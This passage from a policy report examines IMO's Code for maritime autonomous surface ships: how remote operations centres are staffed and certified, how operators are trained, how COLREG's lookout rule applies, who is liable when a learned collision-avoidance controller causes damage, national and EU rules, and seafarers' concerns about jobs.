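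Moving a watch ashore does little to reduce staffing unless each operator watches several ships. One watchkeeping post has to be filled for 168 hours a week. At sea, two officers can each work 84 hours, within the international limits, but they then spend as long at home as they spent aboard, so the owner employs four. Filling the post ashore also takes four operators, each working 42 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and training. If each operator watches three ships, the owner needs about four operators instead of twelve officers. Whether an operator can safely watch several ships in traffic is therefore an economic question as well as a safety question.

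IMO requires a separate certificate for each combination of centre and ship. The table shows the main documents for a centre that operates three ships, two registered in Norway and one in Panama.

| Document | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Safety Certificate | 3, one per ship | The ship, with a record of its approved centres |
| MASS ROC Certificate | 3, one per ship | The centre's fitness to operate that ship, its restrictions and the communications link |
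| Manning document for the ship | 3 | The people who must be aboard, if any |
| Manning document for the centre | 3 | The people who must be ashore for that ship |
| ROC master plan | 1, approved by Norway and Panama | How the centre shares watches and other tasks among the ships |

The rules on safety management and port security also apply to the centre. If a separate company runs it, that company can have its own safety management system and certificates.

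Adding a second ship can mean reviewing a centre's approval again under section 6.4.2, because both ships may need the same operator or spare workstation at once. Every flag state involved must also approve the master plan, so adding a fourth ship from a third country would require three authorities to agree. This is slow, but otherwise each authority might approve its own ship on the assumption that the operator was free to attend to it.

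If a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the authority should review the other certificates it has issued to that centre. An owner with only one centre could therefore lose the use of several ships at once, which is a strong argument for having a second centre.

### Training remote operators

The 1978 convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) applies to people who serve on board ships, so it does not directly cover remote operators ashore. IMO's provisions for these operators are not entirely consistent. Under section 14.1.2, a flag state "may" consider STCW standards for jobs in a remote operations centre, but under section 14.4.2, remote operators should be qualified to at least the STCW level and have further training in remote operation.

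A flag state may also treat the centre as an extension of the ship's bridge or engine room, so that the watchkeeping rules apply there too. According to IMO, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide this. The committee left the details to guidance during the experience-building phase and to binding standards after that.

Under section 14.5.1, a flag state can accept remote work in place of sea service when an operator renews a certificate. This spares operators from returning to sea to stay qualified, but they could then keep a certificate for decades without handling a ship in bad weather. Finding replacements will be harder still, because the first remote operators can learn seamanship on crewed ships, but if those ships disappear, the next generation will need another way to learn it.

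### Lookout by sight and hearing

Rule 5 of COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. It does not state that the lookout must be a person or be on board. Those who favour a functional reading conclude that cameras and microphones suffice if they detect as much as a seafarer would. Others reply that the drafters in 1972 could only have meant human senses, and that the purpose of a lookout is to have someone understand what is around the vessel.

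The MASS Code allows remote operators to keep a watch without being aboard, but it cannot amend COLREG. COLREG lets governments approve departures mainly for the lights, shapes and sound equipment of unusual vessels, and not for the lookout. A functional reading of the lookout rule, which would accept cameras and microphones in place of a person on board, seems reasonable when an operator is watching live images and listening to live sound. It is weaker when software keeps watch alone. A policy that uses only radar and position reports fails on either a functional or a literal reading because it cannot detect fog signals.

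Good seamanship raises a similar problem, because COLREG measures precautions against the ordinary practice of seamen, and there is no established practice yet for supervising a learned controller. After a collision, a court might judge an operator by what a competent officer on the bridge would have done, or by what a competent operator could have done with the images and time available. The officer's standard is better for the crews of other ships, who cannot know who is in charge of the vessel approaching them. But operators may not be able to meet that standard with the equipment they have, so owners should have to provide equipment that lets them.

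### When a learned controller causes a collision

The MASS Code does not settle who is liable or how liability is divided. Its principle that software should be traceable only helps to identify the companies involved. The road map includes IMO's Legal Committee among the bodies that are to review the Code.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning controller steers a container ship into a barge under tow, causing 10 million euros of damage. Under the 1910 Collision Convention, which many maritime countries apply, shipowners pay in proportion to their ships' fault, but if the collision was accidental, each bears its own loss. If a court finds the tug 20 per cent at fault for showing the wrong lights, the container ship's owner owes 8 million euros. If the owner's contract with the software developer caps compensation at 500,000 euros, the owner and its insurers pay the remaining 7.5 million.

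The difficult part is deciding what counts as the container ship's fault. If the master had time to override the policy and didn't, or the owner sent the ship outside the policy's operational design domain, the fault is familiar. If the cause was instead that the developer left tugs with barges out of the simulator, and the owner and master did everything they should, the court would have to decide whether a supplier's mistake counts as the ship's fault. If it does not, the barge's owner would have to sue a developer with whom it has no contract, and prove negligence from training records it has never seen.

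Rule 2 of COLREG holds "any vessel, or the owner, master or crew thereof" to the consequences of neglect. It does not mention suppliers, which there was no reason to consider in 1972, but its wording supports making the owner answer to the victim first. This is also practical, because the owner chose the controller, profits from it and normally has insurance. The main treaty on oil pollution from tankers similarly makes the registered owner liable without proof of fault. However, a developer protected by a low liability cap has less reason to look for flaws, so owners and insurers should negotiate higher caps.

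The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damage to private property but not damage to property used only for business. If the policy was defective, a tug's deckhand hurt in the collision could therefore claim from the developer under the directive, but the barge's owner could not claim for damage to the barge.

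Any claim will depend on the ship's data. IMO wants owners to give the data to the flag state and accident investigators on request, but does not mention injured parties, who would need a court order or the investigators' report.

The master is in the most difficult position, being responsible at all times for a control policy that may leave 20 seconds to correct a mistake. Criminal courts generally look for a personal failing, so a master ashore who never had a realistic chance to intervene should have a good defence. That defence would be stronger if the owner's procedures stated in advance how much time a master needs, because the records could then show that the master had less.

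### National and European rules

National rules differ. A 2020 circular from Norway's maritime authority sets out a case-by-case approval process, based on the same IMO guidelines for alternative designs that underlie the MASS Code's process. This suits a country with a few very different projects. The United Kingdom has instead written rules for a class of vessel. The third edition of its Workboat Code, from 2023, covers boats under 24 metres, most of which are far too small for the MASS Code, and has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels.

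South Korea's autonomous ship law, in force since January 2025, lets the government relax safety and crewing rules for trials in designated areas. Japan has put more emphasis on trials to prepare for regulation. The second stage of Japan's MEGURI2040 programme uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to IMO. China drafted the forms on which the committee based the Code's certificates.

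The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (August 2026) describes the Code as a way to gain experience for the later mandatory rules. It announces no domestic rules and no relief from American crewing requirements, so an owner cannot rely on it as permission to leave the crew ashore.

A flag state's approval may not be enough in another country's waters. IMO reports that some delegations were unsure during the negotiations whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates for trials. The adopted resolution makes "the Administration" responsible, which under SOLAS means the flag state, but it also refers to additional safety measures that governments may need within their own jurisdictions. An owner who wants to test a Norwegian ship in a British port should therefore expect to deal with both governments.

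The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has little direct effect on ships' equipment. Its main requirements, such as human oversight, record-keeping and control of training data, are for high-risk AI systems. These can include safety components in marine equipment, but the requirements do not apply to those components directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it sets technical standards under the Marine Equipment Directive.

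That directive covers equipment that IMO's treaties require flag states to approve, such as radars and autopilots. A learned collision-avoidance controller is a new kind of equipment with no IMO performance standard, so it may fall outside the directive. The AI Act's high-risk duties would then probably not apply to it either, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not shipping. A controller whose failure could cause a collision could therefore have fewer duties attached to it under the Act than software that screens job applicants. The gap matters less if flag states apply the MASS Code strictly, but the Code has no provisions on training data.

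### Governments, companies and seafarers

Governments disagree more about the pace than about the principle. In the committee's debate, some delegations warned against unintended barriers to new technology, and others said that quality should take priority over the 2030 deadline. Many developing countries lack the technical staff to supervise autonomous ships. IMO reports that the Cook Islands asked how the organization would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers from developing countries. The Code does not address this because it covers ship safety, not employment.

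According to *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), parts of the industry are shifting their attention from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones, which still rely on people aboard or ashore. Kei is a vice-president of ABS, which certifies ships of every kind for a fee, so he has no obvious reason to play down the market for unmanned ones. His description also fits the ships in service, most of which still have people aboard.

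Shipmasters and officers have been sceptical of automation for years. In a 2018 survey of maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of unions that represent them, more than 80 per cent saw automation as a threat to seafarers' jobs. The survey predates most of the ships and trials described here. Union members have an interest in the answer, but they also know how much work crews do that isn't in the voyage plan.

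Owners reply that they cannot find enough officers. This is a good argument for moving officers' jobs ashore, where more people may be willing to do them. But the question from the Cook Islands remains unanswered, because many of those who would lose their jobs are deckhands and engine-room hands, who lack the qualifications expected of a remote operator under the Code.
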